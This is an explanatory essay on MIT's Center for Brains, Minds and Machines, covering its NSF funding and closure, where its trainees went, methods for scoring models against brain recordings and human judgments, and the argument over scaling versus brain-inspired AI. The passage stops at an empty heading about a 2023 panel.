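# MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines: its record, its alumni and the argument over scaling

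## The center from 2013 to 2025 and where its people went

The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) studied how brains produce intelligence and how engineers might reproduce it in machines. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) led it, with Harvard University as its main partner, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded it from September 2013 until August 31, 2025. Its director was Tomaso Poggio, a physicist by training who works on vision and the theory of learning. The center grew out of an MIT program that Poggio had proposed with Joshua Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist who builds computer models of human reasoning.

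### Founding, funding and closure

By 2013 AI programs could interpret spoken commands and win at the quiz show Jeopardy. But Poggio concluded that each program did only one thing, and that nobody knew how to build a machine as broadly intelligent as a person. "It's time to try again," he said in MIT News' *Artificial-intelligence research revives its old ambitions*, referring to the hope of AI's founders in the 1950s to reproduce intelligence as a whole. He thought a second attempt could draw on advances in neuroscience and cognitive science since then.

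Patrick Winston, the MIT computer scientist who coordinated the center's research, gave an example of what machines were missing. A man with a glass at his lips is drinking, but if the glass is a few inches farther forward, he is making a toast. A cat catching drops from a faucet looks nothing like the man, yet people say it is drinking too, because they recognize the same story in both pictures. Current models label such pictures easily, but the example shows why the center wanted to study vision, language and action together.

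NSF promised the center $25 million over five years. According to MIT News, 10 of the 20 founding faculty members came from MIT and five from Harvard. The others worked at Cornell, Rockefeller, Stanford, UCLA and the Allen Institute for Brain Science. Nine companies joined as industrial partners, including Google, Microsoft, IBM, the driver-assistance company Mobileye and DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought the following year.

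In *Science and Technology Centers*, the rules for the competition the center won, the National Science Foundation (NSF) offered five years of support that could be renewed for another five. NSF had explicitly set a ten-year limit for an earlier round of the same program. Nothing in the funding record suggests that NSF closed the center out of disappointment.

The center got its renewal. Grantome, a site that republishes public grant records, lists a single award of $40,359,625 running from September 2013 to August 2023. If the first $25 million arrived in full, the second term was worth about $15 million; Grantome gives no yearly breakdown that would explain the drop. The center then had two years of no-cost extensions, which give a project extra time to spend money it already has. It was in such an extension by the time of the *Report to the President year ended June 30, 2024* (2024) from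 the MIT Quest for Intelligence, the MIT-wide research program that housed the center. The Quest's *Report to the President year ended June 30, 2025* (2025) announced that the final extension was ending. Grantome's figure predates the extensions, so the final total may differ.

The center closed because it had run for the longest term NSF allows, plus a grace period. The same limit would have applied to a center that had transformed AI, so the closure doesn't show whether the work was good. Many of the center's researchers also work with the MIT Quest for Intelligence, which has continued.

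### Scaling and brain-inspired AI

The argument over the center's legacy is between scaling and brain-inspired AI. Scaling means improving AI mainly by using larger models, more data and more computation. Engineers keep the basic design fairly constant, usually a neural network that learns from examples, and expect new abilities to appear with scale. Brain-inspired AI uses findings about brains or human thinking in its design or training. Researchers ask how people or animals do a task, then build part of the answer into the machine.

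Brain-inspired AI covered very different work at the center. Poggio and the neuroscientists started from the brain, asking, for instance, how a visual system can recognize a face from an angle it has never seen, and what that implies for the design of neural networks. Tenenbaum's group started from the mind and preferred to work with probabilistic programs, which describe uncertain causes and effects in code and let a computer infer what is likely. Such a program might contain approximate rules for how everyday objects behave physically, and use them to infer from a brief view of a table what is probably hidden behind a cereal box. It can model a person's reasoning well without containing anything that resembles a neuron.

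The people on this side of the argument also want systems that grow. Tenenbaum and his MIT colleague Vikash Mansinghka lead Scaling Inference, a project of the MIT Quest for Intelligence that pursues what the Quest calls an "alternate scaling route" through probabilistic programs. They aim to match or exceed the speed, robustness and flexibility of human intelligence with 100 to 1,000 times less computation than deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. That figure appears as a goal, not a measured result, in the Quest's *Report to the President 2022–2023* (2023) and in both later reports.

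### Training at MIT and Woods Hole

NSF funded the center partly to train people. The award abstract, which Grantome reproduces, promised "a community of researchers" in a new field, the "Science and Engineering of Intelligence". Graduate students and postdocs funded by the center were to have joint advisors, preferably from different research areas. The center's web pages list Owen Lewis, for instance, as a past graduate student of both Poggio and Tenenbaum.

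The center's best-known program was the Brains, Minds and Machines summer course, which ran for three weeks every August in Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Students from neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science took tutorials and did research projects together. The ninth session, in 2022, had 35 students, the usual number before the pandemic. The MIT Quest for Intelligence described them as future leaders who would develop "true biologically-inspired AI". Donors have kept the course going. The 2025 session ran from August 3 to August 24, and the center's funding ended a week later. The center also ran a seven-day workshop on quantitative methods each January and a ten-week summer internship for undergraduates.

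In its retrospective, the MIT Quest for Intelligence (2025) said that "hundreds" of students, faculty and research staff had taken part in the center. It added that alumni of the summer course lead the field in universities and industry, but gave no figures for where they work. Any account of the alumni therefore rests on individual careers, and people tend to remember the successful ones.

### Where the trainees went

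The fullest lists of trainees are on the center's pages for its two leading figures. The page *Joshua Tenenbaum* lists 23 past advisees, of whom seven were graduate students and the rest postdocs, research scientists, assistants or visitors. The page *Tomaso Poggio* lists 18. Both pages give people's roles but not where they went next, and both are out of date. Tenenbaum's page still lists Martin Schrimpf as a current advisee, although he has since left for Switzerland.

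| Person | Connection with the center | Went on to |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Battaglia | Research scientist with Tenenbaum | DeepMind |
| Kelsey Allen | Graduate student of Tenenbaum | DeepMind |
| Andrea Tacchetti | Graduate student of Poggio | DeepMind |
| Joel Leibo | Co-author of Poggio | DeepMind |
| Sarah Schwettmann | Postdoc with Tenenbaum | Co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that examines and evaluates AI models |
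| Kevin Ellis | Graduate student of Tenenbaum | Faculty, Cornell University |
| Tobias Gerstenberg | Postdoc with Tenenbaum | Faculty, Stanford University |
| Ilker Yildirim | Research scientist with Tenenbaum | Faculty, Yale University |
| Max Kleiman-Weiner | Postdoc with Tenenbaum | Faculty, University of Washington |
| Martin Schrimpf | Research scientist with Tenenbaum | Faculty, EPFL in Lausanne |

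The professors in this group worked on varied subjects at the center, judging by the papers on the center's page for Tenenbaum. Ellis taught neural networks to write short programs and check them by running them. Gerstenberg studied how people decide what caused an event, often by imagining how things would have gone otherwise. Yildirim modeled the perception of faces and of hidden objects. Kleiman-Weiner worked on moral judgment and on how players in a game figure out who is on their side. Schrimpf, who came through a master's degree in a Harvard laboratory, is known for Brain-Score, a platform that rates AI models by how closely they resemble brains. These five now have students of their own, which is probably the center's strongest legacy in people, though that legacy is in university research rather than at the companies that build the largest AI systems.

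Allen's career shows how much of the center's agenda a researcher could continue at one of those companies. Her CV lists a doctorate with Tenenbaum in 2021, five years on the center's trainee council and four summers of teaching at Woods Hole. At MIT she studied how people solve physical puzzles by imagining what an action would do, trying it, and adjusting after a failure. By June 2024 she was a senior research scientist at DeepMind, where she pursued a recognizably similar question through neural networks that learn to simulate physical objects. She was still giving talks titled "Physical problem-solving in minds and machines" that summer.

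Leibo and Tacchetti came from Poggio's side. Tacchetti wrote papers with Poggio on how the brain recognizes an action from any viewpoint. Leibo worked with Poggio and their colleague Qianli Liao on backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. In its textbook form, the method sends error signals backward through connections that exactly mirror the forward ones. Brains are unlikely to have such connections, so the three researchers asked how much the mirroring matters.

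Hanlin Tang took a less expected path, from brain science into the business of scaling. He earned his doctorate in the Harvard laboratory of Gabriel Kreiman, a neuroscientist who belonged to the center. The Kreiman Lab's *People* lists him as a research scientist at Nervana, an AI hardware company that Intel bought, and then as a founder of MosaicML, which sold software for training large neural networks at lower cost.

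It is also unclear who belongs to the group. Tejas Kulkarni, who joined DeepMind in 2016, wrote papers with Tenenbaum that the center counts among its publications. But the center's list of Tenenbaum's advisees omits him, and he appears instead on the MIT Probabilistic Computing Project's *Former Members*, the alumni page of Mansinghka's laboratory. Kreiman's undated list, by contrast, includes the laboratory's clinical fellows and high-school students as well as its doctoral graduates, and doesn't indicate whose work the center supported. A broad count could include everyone who passed through a member's laboratory, but a count limited to people on the center's payroll would require information that the public lists don't give.

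### Battaglia's path from block towers to the weather

Of all these people, Battaglia is the best candidate for someone who took an idea with him when he moved. At MIT he worked on intuitive physics, the everyday sense of how objects will move, and with Tenenbaum he modeled how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. The model treated the judgment as a rough mental simulation and used existing simulation software for the physics.

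At DeepMind, Battaglia and his colleagues had a neural network learn the physics instead. They used a graph network, which works on a set of objects and the links between them. To simulate a collapsing pile of blocks, the network applies the same learned function to every pair of touching blocks to compute the effect of one on the other. It adds up the effects on each block and uses a second learned function to predict how that block will move in the next instant. The network repeats these steps a few hundred times, starting each time from the new positions, to simulate the whole collapse. Training adjusts both functions until the predicted movements match recorded ones. Because the functions don't depend on the number of blocks, a network trained on small piles can often handle bigger ones.

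*Relational inductive bias for physical construction in humans and machines*, a 2018 paper that the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines lists among its own publications, explicitly links this work back to MIT. Jessica Hamrick and Allen led the work, and their co-authors included Battaglia and Tenenbaum, the head of the original MIT group. An inductive bias is an assumption that a learner has before it sees any data, in this case that a scene consists of objects and relations between them. The paper returned to block towers. Human volunteers and a graph-network agent had to glue pairs of blocks together so that a tower would stay up, and the agent did better than the people. In the same year, Battaglia was the lead author of a longer paper that made the general case for graph networks, again with Allen as a co-author.

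After that, the comparison with humans fades. The papers with Battaglia that Allen lists for 2022 and 2023 deal with colliding rigid objects and with using learned simulators to design physical things. These are engineering problems that one could pursue without any interest in psychology. Battaglia also co-authored the paper on GraphCast, the weather model that DeepMind published in 2023. GraphCast divides the globe into a mesh of points, computes how neighboring points affect one another, and steps the weather forward six hours at a time. Its method clearly resembles that of the block simulators, but forecasting wind doesn't require a theory of human intuition. GraphCast also learned from roughly four decades of global weather records, which is much closer to the scaling approach than to how a toddler learns by playing with blocks.

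The center deserves only part of the credit even for the first step, the block-tower paper. It came out in late 2013, within months of the first NSF funding, so most of the research behind it must be older. The 2018 paper is good evidence that the center supported the group in which this line of work continued, but I don't think the record justifies crediting the center with the weather model.

### Hassabis, Shashua and Koch

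Poggio's biography on the center's website names three prominent people among his doctoral students and postdocs: Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, Amnon Shashua, who founded Mobileye, and Christof Koch of the Allen Institute. *Tomaso Poggio*, a profile from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, repeats the claim. None of the three is an alumnus of the center, though a reader could easily assume they are.

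Hassabis earned his doctorate at University College London under the neuroscientist Eleanor Maguire, studying imagination and memory. According to Academia Europaea's *Demis Hassabis*, he held a postdoctoral fellowship in 2009 and 2010, split between University College London, MIT and Harvard. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, three years before the center existed. Shashua and Koch trained with Poggio even earlier. DeepMind, Mobileye and the Allen Institute were listed as partners when the center opened, before it had trained anyone.

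Poggio's ties to these companies went beyond teaching. He was a director of Mobileye, and his biography includes DeepMind among the companies that he "was involved in starting, or investing in". Two of the center's nine industrial partners were therefore companies in which its director already had a role or a stake. Senior scientists often invite people they know, but this makes DeepMind's presence on the list weak evidence that the center's research had impressed the company. The center's DeepMind page also collected news about protein structure and rainfall forecasting work that was done by DeepMind rather than the center.

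### What a good placement can show

It would be hard to conclude from the table above that the center's ideas had spread, even if everyone in it had gone to a leading laboratory or university directly because of the center. MIT and Harvard choose their students from a very strong field, and AI companies recruit heavily from both universities anyway. To measure what the center added, one would compare its trainees with similar students in the same departments who had no connection with it, but neither the center's pages nor the Quest's reports include this comparison.

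Employers also hire people for reasons that have little to do with their theories. A doctorate in Tenenbaum's group involves a lot of programming, statistics and experimental design, which are useful to a company that trains large neural networks. Tang's move to MosaicML fits this pattern. Allen's move to DeepMind fits it less well, because she kept her research topic. But a company that large can support many lines of research without building its main products on any one of them.

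Better evidence would be a component of the systems themselves that engineers took from the center's research, kept because it improved performance, and probably would not have found otherwise. The closest example among the careers here is the work on graph networks, but it builds substantially on earlier research on neural networks for graphs, which began outside MIT well before 2013.

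## Testing models against brains and human judgment, 2013 to 2025

The center's researchers tested their models in two ways. Some compared the internal activity of neural networks with recordings from brains. Others checked whether a model made the same judgments as people, including the same mistakes. Both methods measure how closely a model resembles a brain or a person rather than how useful it is.

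### How researchers score a vision model

Most of the brain comparisons concern the ventral stream, the chain of visual areas that primates use to recognize objects. Signals pass from V1, which responds mainly to edges, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where activity depends much more on what the object is. Experimenters show a monkey a set of images and record how strongly its neurons fire. They then feed the same images to a neural network and record the activity of its units, or features.

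No unit in the network corresponds to a particular neuron, so researchers fit a linear map. For each neuron, they find the weighted sum of features that best reproduces its responses to most of the images. They then use that sum to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining images and correlate the predictions with the recordings. They hold images back because a weighted sum of thousands of features can fit almost any responses it was chosen to match.

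Neurons also respond a little differently each time the same image appears, and no model can predict that variation. Researchers show each image repeatedly to estimate the correlation that a perfect model would reach, called the noise ceiling, and divide the model's actual correlation by it. If a model's predictions correlate at 0.6 with a neuron's responses and the ceiling is 0.8, the corrected score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Squaring that score gives the share of explainable variance that the model accounts for, about 56%. Researchers call scores of this kind brain alignment. Some papers report the correlation and others the share of variance, so a reader can't compare their numbers directly.

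### From Yamins to CORnet-S

The modern version of this test comes from the MIT laboratory of the neuroscientist James DiCarlo. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 in two macaques. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of objects such as chairs, faces and boats, at varied sizes and angles and against unrelated backgrounds. The team generated thousands of small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in an image, and measured how well each network recognized the objects and how well it predicted the responses in IT.

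Networks that were better at recognition also predicted IT better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among those the team had optimized for recognition. The team then built a larger network, again optimized only for recognition. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below explained 51.7% in V4, the area that supplies most of IT's input.

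Poggio and his students had designed one of the earlier models, HMAX, to follow what was known about visual neurons. On the hardest images, HMAX recognized objects less accurately than a simple classifier applied to the V4 recordings, even though Yamins and colleagues had trained HMAX on the test images. It predicted IT responses no better than a basic model of V2. In this case, optimizing a network for the task produced a better model of the brain than building one from knowledge of the brain. But the optimized network's layered, convolutional design traces back to research on visual cortex. Accurate recognition alone also didn't explain how well the network predicted IT, because a hypothetical model given every object's correct category predicted IT less well.

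DiCarlo's group later turned the method into a public ranking. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) combined several sets of neural recordings with a behavioral test of object recognition. Two of the three top models, DenseNet-169 and ResNet-101, were ordinary engineering networks. Networks that did better on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, also got higher Brain-Scores, but the relationship weakened above about 70% accuracy. Some smaller networks were more brainlike than many of the most accurate ones. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that modelers would need more guidance from neuroscience to match the brain more closely.

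The third top model, CORnet-S, was their own attempt to use such guidance. It has four areas, named after V1, V2, V4 and IT, and its connections are partly recurrent, so an area's output feeds back into it over several steps. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019) reported in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* that it ranked first on Brain-Score, with far fewer layers than most competitors, and beat similarly compact networks on ImageNet. When they varied the circuitry, recurrence was the best predictor of both scores. A brainlike feature thus helped an AI system, although the comparison covered only small networks.

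### Language models and the language network

In 2021 Schrimpf extended the method to language, working with Tenenbaum and the MIT neuroscientists Evelina Fedorenko and Nancy Kanwisher. They compared 43 language models with recordings from the language network, a group of brain regions, mostly on the left side, that respond much more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. The recordings came from small groups of people who read passages or listened to stories in a scanner, and from five people who read 52 short sentences with electrodes on the brain. On two of the three datasets, the best models predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variance. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to match the brain better, and the team suggested that prediction had shaped the language network too.

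The "nearly 100%" figure is easy to misread because it is relative to a noise ceiling, which can be very low. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), which has Schrimpf as one of its senior authors, re-examined the method and estimated ceilings of only about 0.09 and 0.14 for the two passage-reading experiments. A model with a perfect score on such data would account for just 1% or 2% of the variance in the recordings, and small errors in the ceiling would change its score a lot.

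AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that the usual way of dividing the data had made the test too easy. If researchers assign sentences at random, sentences from the same passage end up in both the set used to fit the map and the set used to test it, and their shared topic helps the prediction. Holding out whole topics halved the raw scores of trained models. Even then, untrained networks with random weights scored about half as high as trained ones. The correspondence remained after these checks, but it was much weaker than the 2021 headline figure suggested.

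### Falling blocks and new letters

Tenenbaum's side of the center mostly tested models against what people say and do. *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (2013), by Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, describes a block-tower model called the "intuitive physics engine". Because people can't judge positions exactly, the model starts with an estimate of where the blocks are and shifts each one slightly at random. It simulates what happens to the shifted tower, repeats this a number of times with new shifts, and averages the results.

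The model's answers correlated with people's at about 0.9, compared with roughly 0.6 for a single simulation from the blocks' exact positions. People commonly expect some precarious but stable towers to fall. The random shifts explain this mistake, because most slightly shifted versions of those towers do fall. The model could also predict which way people thought a tower would fall and how they would allow for some blocks being heavier.

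A simulation model that matches people's answers doesn't prove that people run simulations. *Life and Understanding* objects that a library of equations for rigid objects, with some randomness added, may give humanlike answers without resembling anything in the brain. *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* describes an older theory that people apply learned rules instead. Under this theory, someone who has seen a half-supported cup fall would expect a half-supported plate to fall too.

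In *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain*, Kanwisher, Tenenbaum and their colleagues used brain scans to investigate whether the brain recognizes instability as a visual pattern or works out what will happen next. Activity in frontal and parietal regions distinguished stable from unstable scenes across different kinds of scene, but activity in the ventral stream and the features of standard object-recognition networks did not. These results fit simulation better than simple pattern recognition, though an abstract learned rule could also produce them.

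The other well-known test used handwriting. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) set the task of seeing one example of an unfamiliar character and finding the same character among 20 from that alphabet. Their model treats a character as a short probabilistic program for drawing it, made up of pen strokes, the smaller movements within each stroke, and rules for where strokes join. Given an image, the model searches for programs that could have produced it, then checks how well those programs explain each of the 20 candidates. It learns from 30 other alphabets what strokes are usually like.

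| System | Errors with 30 background alphabets | Errors with 5 background alphabets (two sets) |
|---|---|---|
| People (40 participants) | 4.5% | |
| Program-learning model | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% |
| Siamese network, built for one-example comparisons | 8.0% | |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% |

Lake and colleagues then removed parts of the model to see which ones mattered. Its error rate rose to 14.0% when it had to draw each character as a single stroke, and to 11.0% when it couldn't use what it had learned about how people's drawings of the same character vary. They also had people and the model draw new versions of a character and asked judges which drawings came from the machine. The judges were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

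These are impressive results from very little data, but the designers gave the model a lot of help. They built in the concept of a pen and trained the model on recordings of the pen's movements as well as finished images. A comparable model for recognizing dogs would need a program for how dogs come to look as they do, which is much harder to write.

### What the center paid for

The center's publication lists mark papers as "CBMM Funded" or "CBMM Related". The "Related" label means little, since CBMM applies it even to papers from 2009 and 2010, before the center existed. The paper by Lake and colleagues is labeled "Funded". But Lake and Salakhutdinov had already reported a human-level error rate in 2013, using an earlier version of the same idea, in *One-shot learning by inverting a compositional causal process*. As with the block towers, the center supported a line of research that was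 already well under way.

Brain-Score has only the "related" label, although Schrimpf and DiCarlo listed the center among their affiliations on both that paper and CORnet-S. Yamins and colleagues acknowledged funding from the National Eye Institute and a different NSF grant. So the center housed much of this research, but the breakthrough in predicting the ventral stream had other funding.

### As the models grew

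By the early 2020s, AI companies were training much larger networks than any in the original Brain-Score ranking. If size alone made models more brainlike, scaling would eventually give neuroscientists the models they wanted without special design. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) tested this by training more than 600 vision models under controlled conditions, varying the design, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and the amount of data. They scored the models against recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and on whether they confused the same objects as primates do.

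Alignment with behavior kept rising, while alignment with neurons leveled off. The fitted curves were

behavior: S = 1 − 1.4 C^−0.06

neurons: S = 0.48 − 0.55 C^−0.16

where S is the score, with 1 as perfect, and C is the computation used in training, in units of 10^13 operations. The first curve approaches a perfect score, but so slowly that halving the remaining gap takes roughly 100,000 times as much computation. The second never gets above 0.48. Both are extrapolations from networks trained mostly on about a million images, so a different kind of training might break the limit.

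In the same experiments, CORnet scored higher than other designs when trained on few images, but its lead shrank as the data grew, and the designs ended up at similar levels. Gokce and Schrimpf also found that extra computation improved alignment more when it went mainly into data rather than larger models. In their results, brainlike structure still helped models reach a given score with less data.

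AlKhamissi and colleagues followed eight language models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, through 34 stages of training and measured their alignment with five brain datasets. Alignment rose sharply, peaked after about 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and then stayed flat for the rest of the 300 billion. It followed the models' knowledge of grammar more closely than their world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving. Once the models surpassed people at guessing the next word, they became worse at predicting how long people take to read each word, so their behavior did not keep converging with people's as vision models' behavior had.

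A larger model has more features to put into the linear map, which alone can raise its score. When AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same number of features from every model, average alignment fell as models grew from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, did not make this correction and still found a plateau. In nine people listening to stories, models with 3 billion parameters predicted brain activity as well as models with 14 billion, while models with 1.5 billion scored 0.07 lower. The plateau is fairly convincing because their method, if anything, favors large models, but the improvement from 1.5 to 3 billion could partly reflect the extra features.

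Not every study finds a plateau. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025), Raugel, Rapin and colleagues compared 17 language models with brain signals recorded over 10 hours of an audiobook. Early layers matched early brain responses and later layers matched later ones. This ordering depended on model size and on how much preceding text the model received. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that larger vision models help researchers decode brain activity to identify what a person saw, provided the researchers use an intermediate layer rather than the last one. These tests measure something different from the accuracy of a linear prediction, so size may improve some kinds of resemblance to the brain and leave others unchanged.

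*The Platonic Brain* (November 2026) suggests more caution about the positive findings. It compared vision and language models of different sizes with brain scans and calculated how much similarity to expect by chance. The raw match changed with model size, but the chance level changed in nearly the same way. Brain activity and model features both vary smoothly over time, and two smooth signals can look alike even when they have nothing else in common. The match was still well above chance, but the apparent benefit of size came mostly from this smoothness.

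### Does prediction show a shared mechanism?

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues made the best-known objection to this approach in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, first published in 2022. They argued that a network can predict brain activity for the wrong reasons. In ordinary photographs, for instance, things shaped like cats are also furry, so a network that relies on texture could predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape. They wanted researchers to run controlled experiments that change one thing at a time, as psychologists do, and they listed many known effects in human vision that the networks failed to reproduce.

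DiCarlo, Schrimpf, Yamins, Fedorenko and others replied in *Let's move forward*. They objected that the critics had no alternative model that could take any image and predict both brain activity and behavior. In their view, explaining each psychological effect separately would leave the field with fragments that nobody could compare. They proposed adding more human experiments to Brain-Score so that the failures Bowers cared about would lower a model's ranking.

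The reply is a good defense of keeping the networks until something better comes along, but it doesn't answer the point about mechanism. A model can be the best available predictor and still work differently from the brain. Results from 2026 make that gap hard to ignore. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 vision models with scans of 10 people watching short videos. By linear prediction, the best models matched a person's brain activity as well as other people's brains did, or better. Very different models did about equally well, including one trained on video, one trained to match pictures with captions and one trained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes. They can't all work the way the brain does. (Another person's brain is an easier standard than the noise ceiling, and scans blur together many neurons, so this result is compatible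 with the limit of 0.48 for recordings from monkeys.)

Höfling and colleagues then tried a stricter test. Each visual area in the brain resembles some areas more than others, in a pattern that is very stable from person to person. They checked whether a model layer that matched one area also resembled the other areas in the same pattern. Even top-ranked models often failed. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), which used different scans, likewise found that a model can score high overall and still miss aspects of the brain's response.

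Evidence from language supports the same conclusion. Oota and colleagues compressed language models in ways that made them worse at handling grammar and longer passages, but most still predicted brain activity as well as before. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that models matched brain activity in speakers of Mandarin, English and French. But how surprising each word was could not explain which model layers matched best, which counts against the 2021 suggestion that the models resemble the brain because both predict upcoming words. Shared information about word meanings may be enough to explain the resemblance. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), which Tenenbaum and Kanwisher co-wrote, had already described "at least some correspondence" with the brain's language network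 while disclaiming a one-to-one match.

### Effects on neuroscience and on AI

For neuroscience, the 2014 result has held up best. It gave a reason for IT's responses, which is that a layered system under pressure to recognize objects tends to develop similar ones. This account of what shaped the ventral stream doesn't require the network and the brain to share every mechanism. Models of this type are also useful as research tools. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* describes using one to reconcile seemingly conflicting studies of brain damage in the two species.

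The explanation works less well for V1, the first cortical area in the visual pathway. In *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026), handcrafted filters tuned to the angle and spacing of edges still predicted V1 much better than learned networks. Neuroscientists had described V1 using such filters decades earlier.

The clearest attempt to turn such knowledge into better AI was a 2020 paper that CBMM's *All Publications* marks as funded by the center. DiCarlo's group placed a fixed simulation of V1, including the randomness of real neurons, in front of ordinary vision networks. Across a mix of deliberate attacks and ordinary image damage, the new networks did 18% better than the originals and 3% better than the best existing defenses. The simulation did not become a standard component, and V-JEPA 2 and CLIP, two of the models at the top of the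 rankings by Höfling and colleagues, do not have one.

Ideas also moved from AI to brain modeling. In a center-funded paper on CBMM's 2022 list, a transformer, the design behind large language models, reached the best Brain-Score for visual area V4. The model was trained with adversarial training, which engineers had developed to protect networks from manipulated images.

The handwriting study probably had the widest effect on AI, though more through its data than its model. Omniglot, the collection of 1,623 characters that Lake and his colleagues assembled, became a standard test for systems that learn from a few examples. By 2016, DeepMind researchers were using it to train neural networks that had no built-in representation of pens or strokes.

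## The case that scaling overtook neuroscience, 2019 to 2023

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), argued that AI researchers kept making the same mistake. They would build their own knowledge of a task into a program, which helped at first, but then progress would level off. Eventually someone would get much better results with a simpler method that used far more computation.

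Sutton found this cycle in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Sutton argued that because computation keeps getting cheaper, methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, keep improving long after hand-built knowledge stops helping.

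The essay doesn't mention neuroscience. Sutton criticized researchers for building "how we think we think" into AI systems, and he wanted them to stop looking for simple ways to represent "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". These are close to what Tenenbaum's group put into its programs. The argument applies less clearly to work that starts from the brain. Modern vision networks, as Sutton noted, still use convolution, an idea with roots in neuroscience.

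### The 2020 scaling results

A year later, researchers at OpenAI measured how much size helps. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They tracked each model's loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. For models with enough data and training, the loss followed

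L = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, which is a 5% reduction. At that rate, halving the loss through size alone takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. But the improvement was predictable, so a company could fit the curve to small models and estimate how well a much larger one would do before paying for it. The loss fell in a similar way with more data and more computation, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends ending within the range they tested.

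Their results on design were more awkward for brain-inspired AI. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 altered the loss by only a few percent. If the arrangement of layers matters so little, copying the brain's arrangement may not help much either. The experiments don't establish this, though, because most of the networks were transformers, and the team varied the proportions of that one successful design without searching for a better one.

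*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model of 2020, to this work's advice to put most additional computation into model size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such curves as summaries of particular experiments rather than universal laws, because their slopes differ between settings. The curves still held well enough for companies to keep building larger models, and the models kept getting better.

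### Three claims about neuroscience

*New center to better understand human intelligence, build smarter machines*, NSF's 2013 announcement of the center, stated that to build truly smart machines, researchers "must understand how human intelligence emerges from brain activity". Ten years later, machines could hold conversations, write programs and answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, and their builders had no such understanding. They had scaled up a design that doesn't much resemble a brain. A critic could reasonably conclude that the center had been studying the wrong thing, at least for building AI.

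This criticism can mean that neuroscience never helped AI, that it helped but can help little more, or that making AI more like the brain no longer makes it better. These claims need different evidence, and a person can hold one without the others.

The case that neuroscience hardly helped at all comes from a paper that the center funded. In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Gershman (2024) examines two of the standard success stories, one of which is the convolutional network. In 1959 the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the visual cortex that respond to light in particular places, and their work inspired a network that Kunihiko Fukushima published in 1980. Fukushima's design repeats identical filters across the image, whereas the cells that Hubel and Wiesel found varied a lot in size and shape. This unrealistic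 feature turned out to be the useful one, because identical filters can share the same parameters, which leaves the network far fewer to learn.

The other story involves Sutton himself. He and Andrew Barto studied how animals learn to expect rewards, and Sutton later worked out temporal-difference learning, in which a system corrects each prediction using the next one instead of waiting for the final outcome. Gershman points out that they already had largely the same animal data in 1981, years before the algorithm. In the meantime, they came to understand the mathematical problem better.

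These examples show that biological data weren't enough to produce the algorithms, but the data may still have contributed. Gershman accepts that studies of the visual system inspired convolutional networks and that animal learning loosely inspired Sutton's algorithm. He concludes that biology "is not necessary for progress in AI", though it can point engineers in a useful direction, particularly on energy use. He once suggested that Harvard's new institute for natural and artificial intelligence limit its computing power to the wattage of a light bulb, which is all a brain needs, but the institute didn't adopt the idea.

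The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* argues that AI has moved on from neuroscience. It credits neuroscience with several ideas, including that a network stores information in the strengths of its connections. A decade ago, recurrent networks, with their brainlike feedback, looked like the best way to process language. The transformer, introduced in 2017, has no such feedback, and its central operation multiplies one set of activity values by another, which would be awkward to do with real neurons. The design that benefited most from scaling had therefore dropped a brainlike feature. Engineers have since returned to recurrent designs, partly to save energy, but many of these don't resemble neural circuits either.

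### The panel of October 7, 2023

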